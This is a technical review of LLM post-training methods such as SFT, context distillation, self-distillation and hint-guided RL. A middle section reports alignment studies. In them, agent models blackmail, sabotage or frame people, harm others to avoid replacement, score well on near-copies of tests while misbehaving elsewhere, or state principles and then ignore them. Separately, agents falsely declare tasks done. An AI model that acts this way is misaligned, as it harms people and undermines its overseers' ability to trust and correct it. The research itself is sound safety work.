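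Stopping SFT too early can also cause problems. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started RL on a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT. The runs that started after 1 and 16 epochs eventually collapsed, and the one that started after 8 became the basis of the method. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), the gains from RL jumped once the SFT loss had fallen to about 0.16, and further SFT did no harm. The right number of epochs seems to depend on the task, the data and the model, so the number used in one project is of little use in another.

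The score after SFT doesn't reliably predict the result after RL either. In the experiment with tools, the model scored higher on single attempts at epoch 16 than at epoch 8, but the RL run from epoch 16 still collapsed. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that training only on short examples could improve the score after SFT but often worsened the result after RL. A developer can save several checkpoints, measure the behavior rate and pass@k for each, and start a short RL run from each of the most promising ones.

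Another option is to change SFT itself. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) constrains SFT to preserve more entropy. Models trained this way improved slowly at the start of RL but by the end outperformed those that began with standard SFT.

### When the demonstrations are too foreign

Harder tasks raise a problem that better timing may not solve. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on human solutions to problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. After many epochs, the model had memorized the solutions, and its outputs varied too little for useful exploration. After only a few epochs, its entropy was high, and it could not reliably write in either its own style or that of the solutions.

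Plain RL on the hard problems raised the model's single-attempt success rate from 0.6% to 13.6%. The model that learned from full human solutions reached only 2.0%. It also got worse at problems it could already handle, scoring 33.9% on the 2025 AIME, a math competition exam, compared with 48.1% for the original model.

Qu and colleagues also tried examples that began with part of a human solution and ended with a correct continuation by the model. This did less damage, but the success rate on the hard problems was still only 5.1%. After further RL, the model solved almost no more hard problems than a model trained with plain RL.

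These results can be reconciled with Llama's success on Countdown because the situations were quite different. Llama lacked a few simple habits, and another model had written short examples of those habits. Qwen3-4B-Instruct could already reason at length, and human solutions usually omit the false starts and checks that such reasoning contains. Qu and colleagues conclude that copying the human style disrupted the model's own way of reasoning. This is plausible because the SFT gradient pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

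### Reference-guided fine-tuning

One solution is to keep the expert's ideas but have the model write the solution. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model from the same Qwen3-4B family the first 80% of a human solution as a hint, then had it derive a full solution from the beginning. They fine-tuned the model on the correct results, together with correct solutions it had found unaided. They used only problems the model solved in fewer than 4 of 16 attempts, so that SFT would not overfit easy problems.

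Given 64 attempts at each of OmniMath's 4,428 olympiad-level problems, the model solved 68.6% without hints and 70.8% with them. It solved 5.9% of the problems, about 260, only with hints and 3.6% only without them. Failures with hints were still common, and Wu and colleagues attribute them partly to human arguments that the model could not follow and partly to an answer checker that rejected some sound solutions.

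They then ran RL with *DAPO*, using 64 rollouts per problem. The percentages below are accuracy on three competition-style tests after RL.

| Training before RL | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 60.5 | 39.8 |
| SFT on the model's unaided solutions | 68.3 | 60.8 | 38.3 |
| SFT on unaided and hinted solutions | 70.0 | 61.6 | 40.3 |

Adding the hinted solutions gave the best result on every test, but it beat plain RL by only 0.5 to 2.9 points. Differences this small could partly be chance on exams of about 30 problems. With 16 rollouts per problem, the lead was larger on all three tests, at 1.3 to 3.8 points. This would be expected if the SFT stage helps by making successes less rare, because small groups of rollouts miss rare successes more often. Raising the number of rollouts from 16 to 64 without any SFT improved scores by 3.7 to 6.2 points.

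Direct SFT on the human solutions again did substantially worse, both before and after RL. So there is good evidence that the model's own wording matters, but weaker evidence that this kind of preparatory stage adds much to a large RL run.

### Does imitation teach only the look of a behavior?

A model that learns from demonstrations may write "let me check" without checking anything, or sound modest regardless of what it knows. The SFT loss doesn't distinguish these imitations from the real behaviors, because it depends only on whether the model predicts the right tokens. *What Broke & Why* accepts this limit and treats a good SFT curve as evidence only that the model can imitate the examples.

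Factual questions are the best-studied case of this problem. Suppose the writer of a demonstration looks up an obscure painter's birthplace and gives it as the answer. If the model hasn't already learned this fact, training can reduce the loss by making the model memorize it, but also by making the model more likely to name a plausible town whenever it hasn't learned where someone was born.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than examples that matched what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose linearly.

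In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning a model on facts about new individuals quickly impaired its recall of facts it already knew, while the new facts took longer to learn. Mixing known facts into the training data helped only partly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reduced false answers by adding a small number of known facts late in training.

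*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) separated the effect of unknown facts from that of fine-tuning in general. Within one or two epochs, the model learned the question-and-answer format and scored 93% on known facts that were not in the training set. Its accuracy on those facts then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts, so the drop came from the unknown facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

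A developer can therefore ask the model each factual question several times before SFT, and remove or rewrite the examples whose facts the model never gets right. The same concern applies to other behaviors. An admission of ignorance is a good example only if the model lacks the answer (see the worked case on abstention), and a demonstration that corrects a mistake the model cannot detect may teach it to object without grounds.

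### Demonstrations with reasons

Even a well-matched example usually doesn't show why the response was right, and so where else the behavior belongs. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude in fictional scenarios where it acts as an autonomous agent and could further its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of cases on average. Because good behavior was already common, the experiments are better evidence of how well demonstrations generalize than of how to train behaviors a model rarely produces.

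Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) of similar scenarios in which the assistant never took the unethical action. This reduced the rate of unethical actions only to 15%. They then generated responses with added instructions, such as to think carefully about an AI agent's role and to act openly, and removed the instructions before training. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more often instead of ignoring the bad option. The rate fell to about 3% with the best instructions, and to about 1% with about 85 million tokens of such data.

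A dataset of 3 million tokens, called "difficult advice", worked as well as the 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the assistant never has to act in a dilemma of its own. The model trained on them also behaved better on a broader automated assessment. That broader improvement matters because training on near copies of a test can improve the test score without changing much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

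Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind a behavior can work better than demonstrating the behavior alone. Their results fit this, but the added instructions may have improved the responses in other ways. The "difficult advice" also depended heavily on a final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to agree better with its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and act. Without that step the misbehavior rate was 19%, close to the starting rate, so the advice format was not enough without high-quality responses.

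Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the effects survive RL. They trained versions of a smaller model on documents about the constitution, followed by different sets of conversations, and then ran RL on tasks that target harmlessness. These models kept their advantage over one without the earlier training. That is encouraging, but the RL rewarded much the same conduct as the earlier training taught, so the result does not show that the effects would survive RL that rewards something else. Nor do they claim that their methods would stop a model from learning reward hacking in tasks that encourage it.

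### Explaining the behavior before demonstrating it

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, put the explanation into a separate stage. They start from a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and why. Another model writes many documents that discuss the spec, and the pretrained model trains on these as it did on ordinary text. SFT on demonstrations follows. Researchers call the added stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

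In a toy experiment on the extra stage, Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same demonstrations of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Since the demonstrations were the same, the explanations determined how the models generalized from them.

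They then tried the method on scenarios like Anthropic's, in which an agent learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm. The demonstrations were simple one-turn conversations. Midtraining followed by SFT reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without midtraining, SFT on demonstrations that included reasoning about the spec left the rates at 48% and 14%. With enough of these demonstrations, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without midtraining.

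Other tests have been less favorable. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems. This improved answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. But after training on reasoning tasks, the model did no better on realistic agent tasks than one that had not been trained on the documents. This was not a direct test of Li and colleagues' method, because the documents described AI conduct in general rather than a spec for the model, and no demonstrations of good conduct followed.

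In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which a model assigns crews to trading runs, either by the rules of a charter or by the lowest price. They trained the model first on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 demonstrations in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the demonstrations to favor the lower price cut this to 13%.

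They also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the demonstrations while keeping them in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model tested, followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version not trained on the documents. Both versions fully learned the five rules that the demonstrations covered. The documents therefore helped somewhat with the missing rules, but much less than demonstrations would have. They helped even less when they described the missing rules without examples of anyone following them.

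Replacing the SFT stage with RL weakened the effect further. In a Gemma 4 model without a reasoning step, midtraining raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 when followed by RL. A version that reasons before answering, also trained with RL, often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Asking a model about its principles is therefore a poor test of whether it has learned a behavior, and developers need to measure what it does both before and after RL.

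## Having the model produce the behavior with help: prompts, revisions and self-distillation

If a model rarely produces a behavior on its own but does so readily when asked, it can write its own training text. It first responds with help in its prompt, such as an instruction, a critique of an earlier attempt or a worked solution, and then trains to respond the same way without the help. Researchers call the help privileged information because the model has it during training but not in use. They call the model the teacher when it has the help and the student when it doesn't, even though both start as the same network.

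### Adding an instruction and then removing it

The simplest version is context distillation, which *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced. A developer who wants to train a rare behavior this way can follow five steps:

1. Collect prompts where the behavior belongs, and others where it would be wrong.
2. Add the instruction to each prompt and sample several responses.
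3. Drop responses that show the behavior in the wrong place, score badly or mention the instruction.
4. Delete the instruction, leaving the original prompt and the response.
5. Fine-tune the same model on these examples.

*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) writes the loss as

loss = average over prompts x of KL( p(y | c, x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) )

where c is the help, p is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The KL divergence measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and fine-tuning on sampled responses minimizes an estimate of it. Without filtering, the student's behavior rate therefore moves toward the teacher's. If the instruction produces admissions of ignorance 60% of the time, training aims for 60%. Filtering changes the target to the teacher's distribution over the responses that pass.

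Fine-tuning on the instruction itself would not have the same effect. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* illustrates this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list does not predict that a new text will begin with 64. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on the sentence "If you don't know, say so" learns to predict that sentence, which is different from learning to follow it.

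The help can take many forms. According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), the 2021 work distilled a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant always behaves as desired. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), a model worked through tasks on a scratchpad and was then trained to give the final answers directly. Kutasov and colleagues used the same procedure when they removed the added instructions from Claude's responses to the blackmail scenarios. Consistency training is closely related (see the worked case on disagreement). Inoculation prompting and recontextualization also change the prompt between sampling and training, to control what else the model learns.

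### Why the model's own text does less damage

SFT moves each token's probability toward its frequency in the training examples. When a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, the two already match on average, so the average gradient is zero. If the samples come from the model with help, the average push on each token is its probability with help minus its probability without it, so training changes the model only where the help changes those probabilities. Human text differs from the model's in many other places, and training on it changes the model there too, which fits the damage Qu and colleagues saw after training on human solutions.

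The advantage disappears when the help changes the whole response. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on two sets of 800 correct solutions. The model had written one set unaided and the other with a full solution in its prompt. The figures below are accuracy in percent.

| Training text | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
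|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Written unaided | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Written with the solution in the prompt | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Training on the unaided solutions changed the model little, while training on the aided ones did severe damage, even though the same network wrote both sets and every answer was correct. The aided solutions were also much shorter, at about 2,000 tokens instead of 12,000, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of losing checks and expressions of doubt. Still, it shows that training a model on its own text can harm it. A developer can check for this problem by computing each token's probability with and without the help. If removing the help makes tokens less likely throughout the text, and not just at the few points where the behavior begins, the text is unlike what the student would write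 on its own.

### Draft, critique and rewrite

Sometimes an instruction is not enough, but the model can identify what is wrong with its own response after writing it. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) uses this ability for training. The model drafts a response, critiques it against a written principle, and rewrites it, perhaps several times with different principles. The model is then trained to produce the final rewrite directly from the original prompt, without the critique. For example, a model might draft warm praise for a weak essay, note in its critique that the essay's argument contradicts itself, and rewrite the response to point this out. Anthropic still uses revision, for example in the final step of producing the "difficult advice" data.

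The developer can also use the draft by pairing it with the rewrite for preference tuning. Common methods increase the difference between the rewrite's log-probability and the draft's. If each response has its own logit, this difference equals the gap between the two logits, so the gradient does not shrink when the rewrite is rare. But because the loss depends only on the difference, it can also decrease when both responses become less likely, as long as the draft's log-probability falls further. The developer therefore has to check that the rewrite's own probability has increased.

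*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds critique and revision into reinforcement learning. In each group of eight rollouts, the model first makes four ordinary attempts. It then diagnoses each one, stating whether and why it failed, how to improve it, and at which turn it first went wrong. If an attempt did not fully succeed, the model restarts from that turn with the diagnosis in its prompt. The training example combines the original opening with the new continuation and omits the diagnosis. The gradient excludes the shared opening, so a late mistake does not penalize the sound steps before it.

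R3L also triples the weight of successes (a later section covers such weights) and fine-tunes the model on diagnoses that led to better retries. It does not correct for the help the model had in producing the retries, so the factor p that slows ordinary RL does not apply to them.

On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B earned an average reward of 0.93 with R3L and 0.72 with GRPO. The 7B model already reached 0.93 with GRPO, and R3L added little. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the smaller model scored 0.72 with R3L and 0.47 with GRPO. Removing the retries lowered its R3L score to 0.56, so they account for most of the gain on GSM8K. On ALFWorld, removing them lowered the score only to 0.89, so most of the gain there came from R3L's other changes.

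The method depends on the model's ability to find its own mistakes. On ALFWorld, retries beat the original attempt 74% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B but only 13% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B. On competition mathematics, the figures were 27% and 10%. Shi and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable outcomes, so we can infer little from these results about whether a model can diagnose its own flattery.

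### On-policy self-distillation

In context distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including mistakes the teacher would not have made. On-policy self-distillation avoids this mismatch by having the student write and the teacher score. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced it for mathematics, with reference solutions as the help. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, set out the steps:

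1. The student samples a rollout from the problem alone, up to 1,024 tokens long.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model receives the problem, the solution and the student's rollout. It generates nothing, but computes a probability for every possible next token at each position.
3. The loss compares these probabilities with the student's.
4. The gradient updates only the student.

For a rollout y of N tokens, the loss is

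loss = (1/N) × Σₙ KL( p_T(· | x, c, y before n) ‖ p_S(· | x, y before n) )

and its gradient pushes each token's logit up in proportion to p_T − p_S.

Suppose a question is beyond the model. At the point where the answer begins, the teacher, which has an instruction to admit ignorance, gives "I'm not sure" a probability of 40%, while the student gives it 0.1%. Treat the phrase as one token and everything else as another. This position then contributes

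0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.001) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.999) ≈ 2.09

to the sum, and the phrase's logit gets a push of 0.399. Ordinary RL would give it at most 0.001 on average. The student doesn't even have to sample the phrase, because the loss covers every possible next token. A real phrase has several tokens, though, and the teacher can score the later ones only in rollouts that contain the earlier ones, so the opening has to become more common first.

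The direction of the KL divergence strongly affects how quickly a model learns a rare behavior. Kim and colleagues use the reverse form, KL(p_S ‖ p_T), which weights each token by the student's probability, so the push in the example is only 0.0065. In the first section's simple two-response model, raising the phrase's probability from 0.1% to 20% takes about 8 units of time with the forward form, 96 with the reverse form and 503 with ordinary RL.

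Capping how much any single token can add to the KL sum is a common safeguard, but it can cancel this advantage. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* uses such a cap to keep training stable. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a token above the cap gets no pull toward the teacher. In the example, "I'm not sure" contributes 2.4. With a cap of 0.05, which some implementations use, the update would slightly lower the phrase's logit instead of raising it, and the pull would return only once the student's probability had reached about 35%. He, Li and colleagues used a far lower cap of 10⁻⁷. A developer who wants to teach a rare phrase should therefore remove the cap or check which tokens it affects.

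Robert and Qader report that *Self-Distilled Reasoner* matched or exceeded GRPO on mathematics with one short rollout per problem, while GRPO used eight rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens each. They add that each step takes about twice as long as a GRPO step at an equal budget, so the method's advantage is that it needs fewer steps. They also cite work in which a related method, SDPO, learned a series of tasks quickly and then collapsed, while GRPO-style training retained more. Sampling from the student therefore does not always prevent forgetting.

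### When the teacher has the answer

The 40% in the example applies when the help is an instruction. If the help is the correct answer, the teacher is less likely to express doubt, and the student may learn to sound certain on questions it can't answer correctly.

To study this effect, Kim and colleagues chose 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in 12.5% to 50% of its attempts, and varied how much help the prompt contained. They measured expressed doubt by counting occurrences of ten words, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check".

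| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Average tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Shorter responses explain only part of the drop in doubt words, since their density also fell by two thirds.

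They then trained models on about 14,000 competition problems with either GRPO or SDPO, giving the full solution as help in SDPO. GRPO raised the 7B model's AIME 2024 accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0% and slightly increased its use of doubt words. SDPO reduced accuracy by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023. Removing the reasoning from the solution made the decline smaller, but the model still ended below its starting level. Qwen3-8B also got worse under SDPO. With its long reasoning mode off, its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 25% to 23% while its training score rose a little, so a developer watching only the training score would have missed the problem.

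To test whether the missing doubt words caused the harm, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on those words. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt is part of the cause. The decline could be smaller because SDPO also does harm in other ways, or because the word list misses some ways of expressing doubt. Updating the teacher along with the student increased the harm, because the student's growing confidence carried over to the teacher.

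In the original SDPO chemistry experiments, however, accuracy rose quickly as responses became shorter. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry questions came from only six problem types, and that a coding benchmark on which SDPO did well used the same 131 problems for training and testing. To test whether this narrow range of problems explained the gains, they trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even in training. On unfamiliar test problems, SDPO did worst when the training set was smallest. Expressing doubt seems to matter little on familiar problems, where the model can follow a known routine, but more on new ones.

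The reason may be that a written doubt prompts the model to look again. In an earlier paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, the same group (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cut off failed solutions partway, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the failures then reached the right answer. Some would have done so on a fresh continuation without the phrase, but more succeeded with it. Written doubt was still a poor guide to actual error, because when reasoning models corrected themselves without having found a contradiction, they were on a wrong path only about a quarter of the time. So these phrases are useful as a habit of checking, but counting them doesn't measure how well a model knows its limits.

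Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found the same kind of harm in all five reasoning models they trained with full solutions. Average accuracy on three competition exams fell by 0.8 to 6.4 points. The largest drop, from 37.2% to 30.8%, was in Qwen3-1.7B. The same model improved to 39.2% when it learned from a larger teacher that wasn't given the solution, and fell to 35.0% when that teacher was given it. All these runs had the same limit on the length of training rollouts, so short rollouts cannot be the whole explanation.

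The damage appeared mainly at token limits of 32,000 and above. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000, the trained models did as well as before or better. Kaur and colleagues also looked at positions where no next token had a probability above 25%, which they treat as forks in the reasoning. With the full solution in the prompt, the median share of such positions fell from 8.3% to 3.5%. A larger teacher favored words such as "wait" at these positions without the solution, but discouraged them when given it.

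### What the student learns from the help

These results don't show whether the student learns anything from the solution itself. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers given different kinds of help with a teacher given none. The teacher used its long reasoning mode while the student answered directly, so the student could learn from the teacher even without a solution. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points when the teacher had no help, 1.7 when it saw another problem's answer, 2.4 when it saw a complete reasoning trace and 3.1 when it saw a polished solution. The 1.3-point difference between the polished solution and no help was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

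Most of the gain came from the difference between the two reasoning modes. Content also mattered, since replacing a full solution with one for another problem lowered performance by about two points. When the student trained on its own long reasoning, the same teachers and solutions made it worse, which agrees with Kaur and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues are more skeptical that doubt words are the explanation. The teacher discouraged these words both in runs where training helped and in runs where it hurt. When they removed the loss at the positions of these words, the student used them almost as often as before, and its accuracy did not improve. But they tested this only in the setup where training already helped, so it does not refute the finding that actively suppressing doubt does harm.

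He et al. go further and argue that the solution only changes how much the student thinks. Without a cap on the loss, distillation reduced Qwen3-1.7B's AIME 2024 accuracy from 14.8% to about 9.4% and shortened its responses. With a very low cap, students moved away from the teacher, thought longer and improved. He et al. then deliberately trained students away from the teacher, toward a target proportional to p_S²/p_T, and Qwen3-4B's score rose from 23.1% to 67.1%. Solutions to unrelated problems worked nearly as well, which is hard to explain if the student was learning the content of the solutions.

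He and colleagues ran all of this with the models' long reasoning mode off. The reversed training brought Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B to 41%, 67% and 74%. Kaur and colleagues measured the original models at 50%, 73% and 76% on the same exam with the mode on, so the reversed training may have recovered an ability the models already had in another mode. Reversed training would also be the wrong method for a behavior that the help is meant to bring out, because it moves the model away from the teacher. In the earlier example, it would push "I'm not sure" below 0.1%.

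Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* that the training signal depends on more than the content of the help. In models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, they found improvements only under narrow conditions, which depended on how well the teacher's mode of reasoning matched the student's.

If a full solution gives away too much, a vaguer hint might work better. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests replacing the solution with the name of a strategy, a general framing of the problem, its category or the bare answer. The best of these beat the full solution by 1.4 points for a 4B model and 1.6 points for an 8B model, but the full solution remained best for a 1.7B model. These differences are small, and each score is the best over several checkpoints. Robert and Qader cite a larger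 gain, 5.3 points over the full solution, from a critique that keeps the student's correct steps word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones. The critique may have helped more because it leaves the student's sound reasoning alone.

This evidence comes from giving the teacher solutions to math and coding problems, where the developer wants the student to find the answer itself. An instruction such as "point out any mistake in the user's claim" doesn't reveal an answer, and the change it makes to the output is mostly the desired behavior. The case against using instructions as help is therefore much weaker than the case against using solutions.

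### Keeping the help in the prompt during RL

Imitating a better-informed teacher is riskier for agents, which act on what they write. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. With self-distillation, an agent learned to finish in a few confident steps, as its teacher did, but it lacked the information that made the teacher's steps correct. In one case it declared the task done before computing anything.

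Their alternative, Privileged Self-Practice, uses the help only to produce successful rollouts. When too few of the agent's attempts at a task succeed, a larger model reads the attempts and a reference solution, then writes a short instruction. The agent tries again with the instruction in its prompt, and GRPO trains it on these new attempts with the instruction still in the prompt. The numbers below are averages of eight success measures, in percent, with no instruction at test time.

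| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Self-distillation | Self-practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.4 | 10.6 | 3.4 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.3 | 25.6 | 5.3 | 27.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.0 | 27.2 | 0.6 | 32.5 |

The improvement carries over to prompts without the instruction because both cases use the same parameters. Su and colleagues measured how much the instruction raised the probability of each action. In 78% of successful rollouts, exactly one turn depended heavily on the instruction, and nearly all of the carry-over came from the other turns. This kind of training works well for long tasks in which the agent needs one hint and then carries out many ordinary steps. It is less promising when the rare behavior is itself the step that depends on the instruction, as admitting ignorance would be. The agent might learn to admit ignorance well when told to but still hardly ever do so unprompted.

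## Making success reachable: partial solutions and easier tasks

The prompt can also include the first part of a correct solution, so that the model has less to find before it earns a reward. In a toy problem from Setlur and colleagues, a response is a series of choices between 0 and 1, and exactly one series earns a reward. With 20 choices, a model that picks at random succeeds about once in a million rollouts, and each added choice doubles the number of rollouts needed. If the trainer supplies the first 19 correct choices, the model succeeds half the time and soon learns the last one. The trainer then supplies only the first 18, and the model again has one new choice to find. It can learn the whole series backward this way, with a few rollouts per step.

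Another approach is to mix easier tasks into training and hope that what the model learns from them carries over. Both approaches produce reward quickly, but it's much less obvious that they improve the model on the original prompts, which are hard and come without a partial solution.

### POPE: starting from part of a human solution

Qu and colleagues developed Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE) for the hard mathematics problems on which they had also tested SFT. The procedure has four steps:

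1. Cut a human solution to each problem at evenly spaced points, which gives prefixes of different lengths.
2. Put each prefix in the prompt, with an instruction to study it and continue from where it ends. Keep the shortest prefix from which the untrained model succeeds at least once.
3. If no prefix leads to a success, use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
4. Run GRPO on equal numbers of guided prompts (with the prefix) and unguided ones.

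The prefix is part of the prompt, so the updates never train the model to write it. This avoids the damage that SFT on human solutions did to Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The hard set is the 256 hard training problems, and HMMT is a competition that is usually harder than AIME.

| Training prompts | Hard set, 1 attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
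|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard and guided | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard, guided and 256 easy | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard, guided and 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

The paper's main result is 58% on AIME 2025, compared with 48% for the base model. Most of that gain comes from the easy problems, since the same mixture without guidance reached 57%. Guidance matters much more on the hard set, especially when training also includes easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, guidance raised accuracy on the hard set from 2.2% to 14.0%. Because the model trained on these hard problems, the figures are better evidence that RL found and reinforced solutions than of how well the skill generalizes.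 On HMMT, which the model did not train on, adding guidance to that mixture improved results by 3.4 points with one attempt and by about 10 points with 16 attempts.

Partial solutions reliably produce reward in other domains too. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) used minimal prefixes to train models that recommend products. At the end of training, about 12% of groups had equal rewards on one dataset and 17% on another, compared with 55% and 63% without prefixes. But a model can earn a lot of reward on guided prompts and still fail without the guidance.

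### Why restating the hint helps

In the toy problem, the trainer shortens the prefix one choice at a time until nothing is left. POPE uses a single fixed prefix per problem, so it needs some other way to get the model from solving the problem with the prefix to solving it without one.

Qu and colleagues think that the model closes the gap between guided and unguided attempts by going back over the hint. Reasoning models often recheck earlier steps, so during a guided rollout the model may restate the given steps, question them or derive them again. This takes it to points in the reasoning that it could also reach without the hint. Once it has learned to finish from those points, an unguided attempt only has to reach one of them.

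To test this, they instead told the model to use the partial solution without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. The model trained with this instruction solved more of the guided problems but fewer of the unguided ones, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. On one problem they examined closely, the model trained with the original instruction used ideas from the partial solution in its unguided answer, while the other model took a different approach and used almost none of them.

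This result also makes sense because the updates train the model only on what it writes after the prefix. If the model restates the key idea in its own words and then succeeds, the update makes that statement more likely. If it uses the idea without stating it, the update reinforces only a continuation that makes little sense without the hint. A developer should therefore let the model work through the hint again and judge training by the success rate without hints.

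Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to measure this dependence. The hint reliance of a rollout is

reliance = log p(rollout | problem and hint) − log p(rollout | problem alone)

They average it over the correct guided rollouts and prove that

success without the hint ≥ success with the hint × exp(−average reliance)

Suppose a hint raises the success rate from 0.1% to 50%. The inequality then implies an average reliance of at least ln 500, or about 6.2, so reliance on a very helpful hint is necessarily high at first. The inequality also holds throughout training, so if training lowers average reliance to 2 while guided success stays at 50%, unguided success must have risen to at least 6.8%. Telling the model to use a hint silently probably keeps reliance high, because steps that rest on an unstated idea are unlikely without the hint.

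Xia and colleagues used this measure to train a second model that writes hints. When all eight rollouts on a problem fail, this model reads one failed rollout and a reference solution, then proposes four hints. Its reward is higher when a hint leads to a mix of successes and failures, and lower when the successes depend heavily on the hint. *KnowRL* (2026) distinguishes such hints from solution prefixes because they can convey a general idea without giving any steps.

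The method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 21.9% with GRPO to 24.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 41.1% to 44.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Without the penalty for reliance, the scores were 23.7% and 42.7%, so the penalty accounts for a third to a half of the gain. Each step took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step, and a longer GRPO run might have closed some of the gap. The method divides reliance by the length of the rollout, so the proven inequality doesn't apply to the value it uses.

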